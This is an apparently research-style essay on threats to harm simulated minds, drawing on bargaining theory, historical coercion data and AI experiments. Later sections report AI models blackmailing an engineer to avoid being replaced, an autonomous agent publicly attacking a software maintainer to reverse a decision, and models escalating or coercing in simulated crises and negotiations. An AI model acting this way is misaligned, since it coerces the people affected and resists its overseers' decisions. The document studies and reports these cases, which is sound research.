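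The target can obey the rule in two obvious ways, and both have drawbacks. If it caps the value, then beyond some point it no longer cares whether another billion minds suffer. If it instead lowers the probability at least as fast as the stakes rise, it may become impossible to convince. *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this with a shabby stranger who offers to save a vast number of lives for five dollars. Someone who started with a small enough probability would have to keep calling the offer bogus even after the stranger snapped his fingers and made a giant silhouette appear.

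The League's threat is much less exotic than these cases. It depends on computers and on a view of consciousness that many philosophers hold. People insure their houses against events far less likely than 3 per cent, so the Union could not dismiss the threat just by calling it a mugging. It would need another reason to refuse, such as expecting that giving in would invite further demands.

### Rules for creating and treating digital minds

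Most proposals to regulate digital minds are about neglect and exploitation, but they would also restrict the supply of hostages. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) suggests that principles similar to Britain's rules on animal research might guide research on some digital creatures. Those rules require licences for the project, the staff and the establishment when experiments use living vertebrates. Researchers must also replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their pain. Bostrom adds that precautions that take little money or effort make sense even while nobody knows whether such digital creatures can feel.

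Bostrom and Shulman want rules on the creation of digital minds, to prevent anyone from making minds whose lives would not be good enough, and something like child protection services for those that exist. Because abuse could happen inside any suitable computer, they think society must be able to monitor privately owned machines. The inspector could be a digital mind, with published source code, that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

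The inspector would also need to be able to recognise a mind. Arbital discusses a more modest test that would sort programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", and expects even this to be very hard to devise. For example, a regulator could not simply approve every simulation of gravity, because a large enough gravitational system could encode a computer that encodes a person. A threatener could disguise simulated minds in this way.

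*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. He fears an explosion of artificial suffering, but a moratorium that held would also delay the knowledge needed to threaten simulated minds. *Artificial Persons* discusses a more permissive rule, under which developers would build only systems that are clearly conscious, if that is possible, or clearly not. This would leave society with fewer hard cases, but it would also make threats against the clearly conscious systems more believable.

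Inspection has a similar drawback. An inspector able to certify that the League's computers contain no suffering minds could also certify that they do, giving a threatener the proof it otherwise lacks. Inspection would also require the League's consent or an authority above both powers, because the Union can license and search computers only on its own territory, and the League writes the rules for the machines on which it would run its hostages.

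## Why some threats are carried out

If Alice presses her button, she and Bob lose $10,500 between them. Both would be better off if she didn't press it and he paid her either nothing or any sum below $10,000. Two rational people who knew each other's situation ought to reach one of these outcomes, so we need to explain why some threats are carried out.

Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Fearon argues that such splits always exist if the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide the stakes finely enough. An explanation of a war therefore has to say what stopped the two sides from finding a bargain they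 both preferred, not just that both expected to gain from fighting.

Fearon thinks rational states can miss such a bargain because they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, because they cannot commit to keeping a deal, or because they cannot divide what they are disputing. Clifton suggests that research in this tradition could also help explain when powers make threats and carry them out.

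The comparison with war is imperfect, because a state that goes to war may win, but Alice cannot gain anything from Bob once he has refused.

The puzzle also concerns only losses that the parties themselves care about. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflict that is bad by the values of artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's) from conflict that is bad only by ours. If the League could run its simulations using almost no resources, it would have little reason to avoid running them, however much the minds suffered.

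### What the threatener does not know

The League may not know how much the Union cares about simulated minds. Suppose the Union would give up at most *v* star systems to prevent the simulations, and *v* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Only the Union knows *v*. The League demands *d* systems and has bound itself to run the simulations if the Union refuses, even though running them would leave it worse off by the equivalent of *c* systems.

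The Union pays if *v* is above *d*, which happens with probability (100 − *d*)/100. Otherwise it refuses, and the League has to follow through. The League's average gain is

*d* × (100 − *d*)/100 − *c* × *d*/100 = *d* × (100 − *c* − *d*)/100

which is largest when *d* is half of 100 − *c*. If following through costs the League 20, its best demand is 40. The Union then refuses whenever *v* is below 40, so the League ends up carrying out 40 per cent of such threats.

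| Cost to the League of following through | Best demand | Chance that the Union refuses and the League follows through | League's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| 60 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | none worth making | 0% | 0 |

It is rational for the League to accept a 40 per cent chance of refusal. If it demanded only 10 systems, the Union would refuse just a tenth of the time, but the League's average gain would fall from 16 to 7. Fearon proves a similar but more general result about war, that a state unsure of its rival's costs will run some risk of fighting, provided its own costs are low enough. If the League knew *v*, it would demand just under that number, and the Union would always comply.

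When the Union refuses a demand for 40 systems, it values the harm at only 20 systems on average, though the minds may suffer no less than they would if it valued the harm more highly.

If the Union told the League what *v* is, the League couldn't trust the answer. A Union with a *v* of 90 would claim to have a *v* of 5 if that lowered the demand, so the League learns nothing from the claim. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and the reason is again that they couldn't have trusted the answer. In Fearon's model, announcements that a state can make without giving up or risking anything leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged.

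Announcements are more believable when they require a sacrifice, and Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances as ways for a state to show resolve. The Union could similarly make a sacrifice to show indifference. It might, for example, leave simulated minds on its own territory without legal protection, which would do harm even if the League never made a threat.

The League has secrets too, and the Union may refuse because it wrongly thinks the League is bluffing. In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russia refused to compromise because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japanese leaders knew much more than the Russians about how good Japan's army was, but Russia had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, the League might be unable to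 prove that it had the necessary computers without showing the Union where to bomb.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such failures to be especially likely between humans and AI systems. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

The example is somewhat artificial in that the League cannot change its demand. Once the Union has refused to give up 40 systems, the League knows that *v* is below 40 and would do much better to ask for 10 than to run the simulations. But if the Union expected a second, lower demand, it would often refuse the original one even when *v* was 60 or 70. The League therefore has a reason to rule out second offers in advance, which removes the easiest way to avoid running the simulations after a refusal.

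### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Even if the League and the Union knew everything about each other, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Both sides might have preferred a deal limited to the islands, but Stalin had no way to bind himself to one.

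Star systems are worse than islands in this respect, because the League could use them to build more computers and threaten more minds. Suppose the Union values the disputed systems at 10 and avoiding the threatened harm at 30. If this were the only demand, the Union would do better to accept it. Now suppose the extra computers would let the League make a second threat, twice as large, and demand 25 more, which it could not do otherwise. The Union would then lose 35 in total by conceding and 30 by refusing, so it does better to refuse, and the League may carry out its threat. Both would have preferred a single, final transfer of the original systems.

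This problem requires fairly special conditions. Fearon notes that territory creates it only if the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. If the parties can hand over territory in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the bargain.

Fearon explains preventive war in a similar way. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it understands it correctly, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. The Union might attack the League's data centres before the League finished them, even if the League sincerely wanted to avoid a war.

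In these examples, powers fight because they cannot bind themselves. Threats add the opposite danger, since the League must bind itself to be believed and may then have to carry out a threat when it would rather not. Clifton observes that enforceable contracts have brought human societies large gains from trade. But the law doesn't typically let people arrange to be punished for failing to carry out a threat. Powers that could commit themselves to anything would have the benefits of contracts, but they could also bind themselves to carry out threats.

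### Stakes that the parties will not divide

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his explanations. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but states can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

Clifton adapts an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that makes the same point. Two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they agree on the odds, perhaps because they both trust a war simulator, they can instead let a single run of the simulator decide who gets the territory, which is worth 60 to the stronger country and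 40 to the weaker. The countries must still agree on the odds and the loser must accept the result, so the problems of information and commitment remain.

The League and the Union are arguing over star systems, which they could easily divide. Bargaining is harder when one side regards the bargain itself as shameful. The Union might hold that giving in to a torturer is always wrong, and so refuse to give up even one barren planet. This could be an admirable principle, and it might discourage threats if rivals knew about it in advance. If the League learned of it only after committing itself to carrying out the threat, the minds would suffer.

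### Fanatics

Althaus and his co-authors discuss this sort of refusal in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics often hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. If two groups hold incompatible sacred values about the same holy site, no division of it will satisfy both.

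The authors list five causes of war, drawing partly on Fearon, and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them. Fanatics refuse to compromise, tend to overestimate their chances of winning, and set up autocracies whose leaders don't bear the costs of war. Other people also believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. Someone who thinks you are evil may well hurt you if you refuse a demand, but you have less reason to expect good treatment if you comply, since they will still think you deserve punishment.

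The target's reason to concede depends, as before, on how much conceding reduces the chance of harm. Suppose an ordinary threatener would harm the target 40 per cent of the time if it refused and 5 per cent of the time if it conceded. Conceding then reduces the risk by 35 percentage points. A fanatic might carry out its threat after 90 per cent of refusals but also harm 70 per cent of those who concede, so conceding reduces the risk by only 20 points. The target therefore has less reason to obey the fanatic, even though the fanatic's threat is more believable.

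Althaus and his co-authors also say that credible threats give fanatics more bargaining power, which seems to have the opposite effect. Which effect is larger depends on whether fanaticism raises the chance of harm more after a refusal or after a concession. A fanatic who wanted territory and kept agreements would be very effective at extortion, while one who broke agreements would get fewer concessions and carry out more threats. They support their argument about promises with cases such as Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union despite the two countries' non-aggression pact. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it operates.

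### A game of Chicken

Sometimes both parties stand firm only because neither knows which of them will give way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or keep going. In Clifton's version, neither driver gains or loses anything if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. In the dispute over the star systems, the equivalent of a crash is that the Union refuses to withdraw, the League refuses to back down, and the threat is carried out.

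The game has an equilibrium in which the League keeps going and the Union swerves, and another with the roles reversed. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.) Nobody crashes in either. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If your opponent keeps going with probability *q*, your average payoff is −*q* if you swerve and (1 − *q*) − 10*q* if you keep going. These are equal when *q* is 0.1, so each side keeps going 10 per cent of the time and they crash 1 per cent of the time.

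Now let a crash cost the threatener *A* and the target *B*, with both above 1. To keep the threatener indifferent between its options, the target must stand firm with probability 1/*A*. By the same reasoning, the threatener must stand firm with probability 1/*B*. They crash with probability 1/(*A* × *B*), and the target's expected loss from crashes is

*B* × 1/(*A* × *B*) = 1/*A*

The target's own loss has dropped out, leaving only what a crash costs the threatener.

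| Threatener's loss in a crash | Target's loss in a crash | Chance of a crash | Target's expected crash loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

Making the threat a hundred times worse does not change the expected loss, because a crash becomes a hundred times rarer. The expected loss does rise when the threatener gives up less by carrying out the threat. In the example with private information, threats were also carried out more often when the League gave up less by doing so. The effect therefore appears in two quite different models.

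The formula measures harm by how much the target cares about it, which may be much less than the victims suffer. Suppose the simulations would do 100 units of harm and the League would lose 10 in a crash. If the Union gave the harm its full weight, they would crash 0.1 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 0.1. If the Union gave it a tenth of that weight, they would crash 1 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 1. In this equilibrium, the expected harm to the victims is greater when the target undervalues their suffering.

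The payoffs in this example are invented, and I would not use it to predict how often powers will crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's boldness oddly depends on its opponent's losses and not on its own, whereas real governments with more to lose would probably become more cautious. Governments can also talk beforehand, learn from earlier disputes and settle into one of the equilibria without a crash. An average can also hide what matters most to someone worried about extreme losses, since a 0.01 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 have the same expected loss.

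### Racing to commit

In a game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. If both do it, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will often have a similar incentive to commit first. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

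The order in which agents learn about each other matters, rather than the dates on which they adopt their policies. Two powers in distant parts of space might adopt their policies centuries apart without either knowing of the other. When they meet, neither has had the chance to adapt to the other, so it is as if two drivers in a game of chicken had thrown out their steering wheels at the same time.

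The policies need not be aggressive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying by different standards of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

These can clash. Suppose two powers are dividing 100 star systems, and the smaller has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each power 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the systems in proportion to the most each power could hope for, which is 100 for the larger and 50 for the smaller, so the larger gets about 67 and the smaller about 33. If the smaller power has committed itself to the Nash solution and the larger to Kalai–Smorodinsky, their claims add up to about 117. Each sees the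 other's claim as bullying and has bound itself to punish it, so they could go to war over 17 systems even though both set out to be fair.

According to Kokotajlo, intelligent agents might see this coming and still not wait, because each gains individually by committing a little earlier than the others, even though they would benefit collectively from learning more first. He also considers the objection that costly fights over threats are rather rare among humans today. But an AI system might be able to make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, which people cannot do, and it might have less to fear from retaliation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but luckily couldn't commit herself to it.

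Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and others have doubted it. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments, such as the 17 systems above, from escalating to disaster. That would help considerably, but it falls well short of the easy solution claimed in the title.

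### Threat auctions

Several powers might also want to extort the same target. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines them outbidding one another with ever larger threats, which he calls a "threat auction". Suppose three powers each demand the same star systems from the Union. The Union can satisfy only one of them, so one or both of the others may carry out their threats.

Baumann tentatively thinks that such auctions would not work very well. The more threats the Union faces, the more it would lose by giving in to all of them, so a policy of never giving in becomes more attractive. If the three powers expect the Union to adopt this policy, they have little reason to threaten it.

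This argument depends on when the powers learn of the Union's policy. If each power learns of it before committing itself, the policy may prevent all three threats. If they have already committed themselves, it leaves the Union facing three powers bound to carry out their threats. An auction among powers that are also racing to commit would therefore be much more dangerous than the one Baumann doubts.

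### Whether better prediction helps

Many of these failures come from one side misjudging the other, so powers that can predict each other well might stop carrying out threats. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse, and so make no threat. It might equally well commit itself in a way the target can verify, and the target would then give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution, and thinks it unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target.

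If only one side can predict the other, the predictor may do worse. Suppose the League can read the Union's plans perfectly but the Union cannot read the League's. The Union can resolve never to give in, and the League will see that the resolution is sincere. The League cannot make an equally visible commitment, because the Union has no way to check it. Baumann reports this argument without fully endorsing it. The argument assumes that the Union can make such a resolution and that the League hasn't already committed itself.

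How each side makes decisions also matters. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause may give in to a sufficiently credible threat, because the threat has already been made and refusing cannot undo it. Under some decision theories, an agent also considers that a good predictor would have foreseen its choice. Such an agent refuses if refusing makes it likely enough that nobody would have threatened it in the first place. It might even commit to ignoring any evidence that a threat is credible, which protects it from good predictors but could be disastrous against a threatener that never tried to predict it.

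Who wins the bargaining matters less to the victims. In Baumann's case of perfect prediction, they are safe whether the target gives in or the threatener never makes a threat. But the target may have good reason to remain unpredictable. In the earlier example where the League lost 20 by following through, the Union gave up 40 systems 60 per cent of the time and otherwise suffered a loss averaging 20, for an expected loss of 32. If the League knew *v* exactly, it would take nearly everything the Union was willing to give up, or 50 systems on average. The League would then carry out none of its threats, down from 40 per cent, but the Union would be 18 systems worse off. The Union would therefore have an incentive to keep its values secret, even though this would put the victims at risk.

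Greater openness can also make commitments more dangerous. Clifton points out that a country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device in time to object. But in a game of chicken, a driver gains little by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Better prediction removes some of the mistakes that lead powers to carry out threats, but it also makes early commitments more rewarding. If two powers each commit before checking what the other has done, they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to avoid carrying out their threats.

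## How often threats succeed or are executed among states and AI agents

The League carried out 40 per cent of its threats in the example with private information, but that figure came from invented payoffs. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiles 210 historical episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military action if it refused.

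### Military threats between states

Sechser counts a threat only if it demands a material change, such as handing over territory, cutting a tariff or dismissing an official. He leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to American troops not to cross into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed and so the warning demanded no change. He also leaves out threats between enemies already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. A threat against two states counts as two episodes, as with the Soviet threat to Britain and France over the Suez Canal in 1956.

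States made about 2.5 such threats a year, with a peak in 1935–39, when Germany and Japan were expanding. When each pair of threatener and target is counted separately, democracies made 36.4 per cent of the threats and autocracies 36.0 per cent, although autocracies outnumbered democracies in most of those years. Keeping autocrats out of power would evidently not have ended threats.

The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. In the other 123, it complied only partly or not at all. Sechser compares this with two studies that found deterrent threats worked 50 and 59 per cent of the time, but he warns that states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

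It is harder to say how often threateners followed through. Sechser recorded whether the threatener used violence in each episode, and whether 100 or more people on the target's side died, but his article gives no totals for either. Targets did not fully comply in 123 episodes, so threateners can have punished a full or partial refusal in at most 58.6 per cent of all cases. The true share must be lower, because some threateners backed down. For example, Iran refused in 1979 to release the hostages it had taken at the American embassy, and the American threat of force had faded by the time Iran let them go in 1981.

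Unlike the League, states can also gain from carrying out a threat. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies got what they had demanded by driving it out. Some governments even hope for a refusal. Austrian leaders made their 1914 ultimatum to Serbia, which predates Sechser's data, so harsh because they wanted an excuse for war. The rate at which states use force after a refusal is therefore probably higher than the rate for an extortionist with nothing to gain from following through, unless the extortionist had committed itself to its threats more firmly than states can.

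Sechser's 41.4 per cent success rate covers only threats that were made and recorded. Threats that work in private may leave no trace, and he found a public news report from the time for more than 90 per cent of his cases, which suggests that his data include few secret threats. If another 100 threats had succeeded in secret, the success rate would be 60 per cent, and the maximum share of threats that could have been executed would fall to 40 per cent. The recorded rate is also biased upwards, because a state that expects a refusal may never make its demand.

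### Why strong states often fail

One might expect powerful states to get their way more often. Sechser's figures point the other way.

| Threats in Sechser's data | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spent the same or less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
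| Threatener had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

These are raw comparisons, and Sechser presents them as such. A weak state would be foolish to threaten a stronger one unless it had a good chance of success, so the few that do are not representative of weak states. Strong states may demand more. They may also get many concessions without making a threat, which would leave only the stubborn targets in the data.

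Sechser's own explanation is based on reputation. A target that gives in shows that it can be pushed around, and this is more worrying when the threatener is powerful enough to make further demands. In *Goliath's Curse* he argues that a threatener could overcome this problem by asking for less or offering something in return. But military strength worsens the threatener's information problems, so a strong threatener may misjudge how much it needs to concede.

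Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states' coercive threats succeed about a third of the time. He attributes the failures to a different fear, that the target will be punished even if it complies. His examples are the efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the inequality for a target's decision, this fear corresponds to *q*, the chance of suffering harm after conceding. Pauly calls this an "assurance dilemma", because whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise of restraint less believable. For example, a League with overwhelming computing power could certainly run its simulations, but that same power would mean nothing could stop it from running them after the Union withdrew.

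The United States did somewhat better after the Cold War, when it had no military equal. But its attempts to coerce other states between 1991 and 2018 still failed as often as they succeeded, according to the Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020).

Threats can also make a target more determined to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* reports survey experiments that found strong evidence of this effect, and weaker evidence that it is caused by honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. An AI system might have no sense of honour but could still care about its reputation, which would give it a reason to refuse that does not depend on human psychology.

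Refusals are common even when the two sides are very unequal, and after each one the threatener must either back down or carry out the threat. The data show much less about rivals of similar strength. Only 20 of the 242 pairs in Sechser's data consist of two major powers, as the League and the Union would.

### Attacks on civilians and demands for ransom

Attacks on civilians by militant groups offer a rough test of whether it helps to aim a threat at people the target cares about, which Sechser's figures don't show. According to the Jerusalem Post, a study by the political scientist Max Abrahms found that such attacks make government concessions less likely. The study distinguishes political demands, such as the removal of foreign troops, from material ones. It also found that democracies are less likely than other governments to give in to terrorists, despite the popular belief that they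 can't bear civilian losses.

If that is right, caring about the victims is not enough to make a government concede. But these groups had already done the harm, and a group that has just killed many people will struggle to persuade anyone that it will stop once it gets what it wants. The League, by contrast, can make its demand before it hurts anybody. Groups that attack civilians may also want things that no government would grant, in which case any method would have failed.

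Kidnapping is closer to the League's threat, because the kidnapper holds the victims and asks for something in return for sparing them. Researchers have mainly studied whether concessions encourage more kidnapping. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift over time. It found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over 1978–2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

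According to a literature review from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, the theories and evidence on how concessions affect later attacks are inconclusive. The review covers all kinds of attacks, so it does not directly contradict the kidnapping results. In one theory it describes, concessions satisfy the moderates in a violent group and leave the extremists in charge, which makes the group more dangerous after a deal.

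Even if concessions encourage kidnapping, refusing to pay is not necessarily better for the victims. Suppose that paying leads to 75 per cent more kidnappings, and that kidnappers kill 10 per cent of their hostages (an invented figure) when governments pay. For every 100 kidnappings if governments refuse, there would be 175 if they pay, with 17 or 18 deaths. Refusal would then save lives only if kidnappers killed fewer than about 17 in 100 hostages when nobody pays. The Union faces the same calculation with far more victims, and it cannot estimate from past cases how often a League carries out its threats.

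### Nuclear crises played by language models

AI models can simulate disputes that no government would risk just to gather data. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

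Threats mostly failed. Payne looked at 268 actions at the nuclear level, from alerts to strikes, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and the opponent de-escalated after 18 per cent of those uses. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which started with a minimal one, even when it was losing badly.

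All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. Both times, the action GPT-5.2 had chosen was already extreme, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The bargaining models leave out accidents as a cause of executed threats, and accidents become more dangerous the closer a threatener is to all-out war.

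In one game, Gemini threatened to launch its whole arsenal at its opponent's cities, saying "we either win together or perish together". This was the closest the tournament came to the League's method of threatening to harm a population unless a demand is met. Gemini did not carry out the threat; all-out war occurred only in other scenarios.

The framing had a large effect. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost every match against the other models. It won 75 per cent of games with a deadline, and its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point scale of escalation rose from 175 to 900. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that contained them. The prompts also cast one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. A model in such a game has little reason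 to give way, because doing so could lose it the match, while escalation kills no one.

So we can infer little from these rates about how often powerful AI systems would go to war. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative. A rival that had watched it in the calmer games would have had good reason to think it harmless, and some of its opponents reasoned this way shortly before it struck. Powers that judge each other by their behaviour in small disputes could make the same mistake in a large one.

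### When models choose blackmail

Payne's models had instructions to win a conflict. In a test that Anthropic made public in 2025, an AI model working for a fictional company learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless the engineer left it running. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

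These rates measure how often models made a threat, not how often an engineer would give in or a model would follow through. They show that a system can use extortion to protect something else, without any wish to hurt the victim, which fits the argument about indifferent threateners.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the blackmail by earlier models to gaps in their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When a situation was unlike a chat, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in such stories.

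Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in their tests, but its rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user on an ethical problem, lowered the rate just as much. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test can hide a problem instead of solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

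*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a very small replication on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with three runs per model and prompt style. The models refused, or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. Developers may have trained their models against this famous scenario, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

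Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such scenarios and found other kinds of misconduct in recent models. They caution that their rates are rough because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They also describe a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent made no threat beforehand and the harm was small, but this was a real case of an AI system coercing a person.

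The fall from 96 per cent to zero shows that capable systems' readiness to blackmail depends heavily on training. This is reassuring about threats between powers only if the trainers want a system that refuses, and the League's leaders might want one that makes effective threats.

### Models told to threaten each other

In one experiment from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one assistant to get its preferred slot by coercion and gave it tools it could use against the other. They tested 18 pairings of models, with about 100 runs for each pairing.

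| Instruction to the first assistant | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Assistants that used coercion got their preferred slot much more often than those that negotiated fairly, which got it only 2.7 per cent of the time, but coercion also led to breakdowns. Smith and colleagues scored a preferred slot as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5 and no deal as 0, and by this measure the gains and losses from coercion largely cancelled out. Coercion helped the first assistant in nine pairings and hurt it in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most breakdowns, and with persuasion, talks usually broke down because it offered a compromise that the other side rejected. The share of breakdowns under coercion may be somewhat too high because those talks were limited to eight turns instead of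 twelve.

In separate tests where a request needed an AI reviewer's approval, coercion worked less well than persuasion or deception. Reviewers that refused usually pointed out the threat and disregarded it.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of its 2,221 runs across all the experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 2,240. All of these threats occurred in the scheduling talks, and none went further than a bad report on the other assistant's cooperation. The experimenters had asked for coercion, so the results for the remaining models measure skill and obedience more than inclination.

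Neither assistant had much at stake, since a failed meeting is a trivial loss. Still, the result fits what the bargaining models lead us to expect, which is that a party that holds out for more wins more often but also wrecks more deals. Deception led to more wins and fewer failed deals than holding out did. A power that could deceive its rival might have less use for threats, though it could also make threats and lie about what it was ready to do.

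None of these assistants could bind itself to punish a refusal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues expect that developers will want to give AI agents ways to commit themselves, so that the agents can trust one another. They warn that this would also make threats more credible. For instance, coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if their owners could tie an attack to complicated conditions. Hammond and colleagues argue from theory and examples and do not estimate how often this would happen.

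Ransomware, another of their examples, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the files, which is the kind of assurance Pauly finds missing when strong states make demands. If AI systems could make binding promises of restraint as well as binding threats, extortion might succeed much more often than it has among states. More targets would give in, so fewer threats would be carried out, but the higher success rate would also tempt more parties to try extortion.

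### Suffering created only to bargain

Sechser's data, the research on hostage-taking and the experiments with AI models include no case of anyone creating large-scale suffering purely to win a concession. Kidnappers seize people who already exist, and armies that threaten civilians usually also have military aims. The people at risk in the AI experiments were fictional.

The absence of such cases is weak evidence about simulated minds, because nobody yet knows how to make a program that certainly suffers, so nobody has had the chance to use one as a hostage.

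Animals are a better test because farmers breed them by the billion and many people would pay to spare them pain, so a threat like Alice's has long been possible. Yet Forethought illustrates it with invented characters rather than a real case. Police and laws against cruelty presumably deter some would-be extortionists. People who care about animals are also scattered, and few could pay a large ransom alone. The Union would have neither protection, because it is a single rich target and no court has authority over the League.

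## Whether more powers mean more threats

Clifton's remark that a single dominant actor looks safer from conflict applies only once that actor is dominant, because rivals may fight to stop anyone from becoming dominant. Clifton also suspects the question is less simple than it looks, because scholars of international relations have disagreed since the 1960s about which distributions of power are most peaceful.

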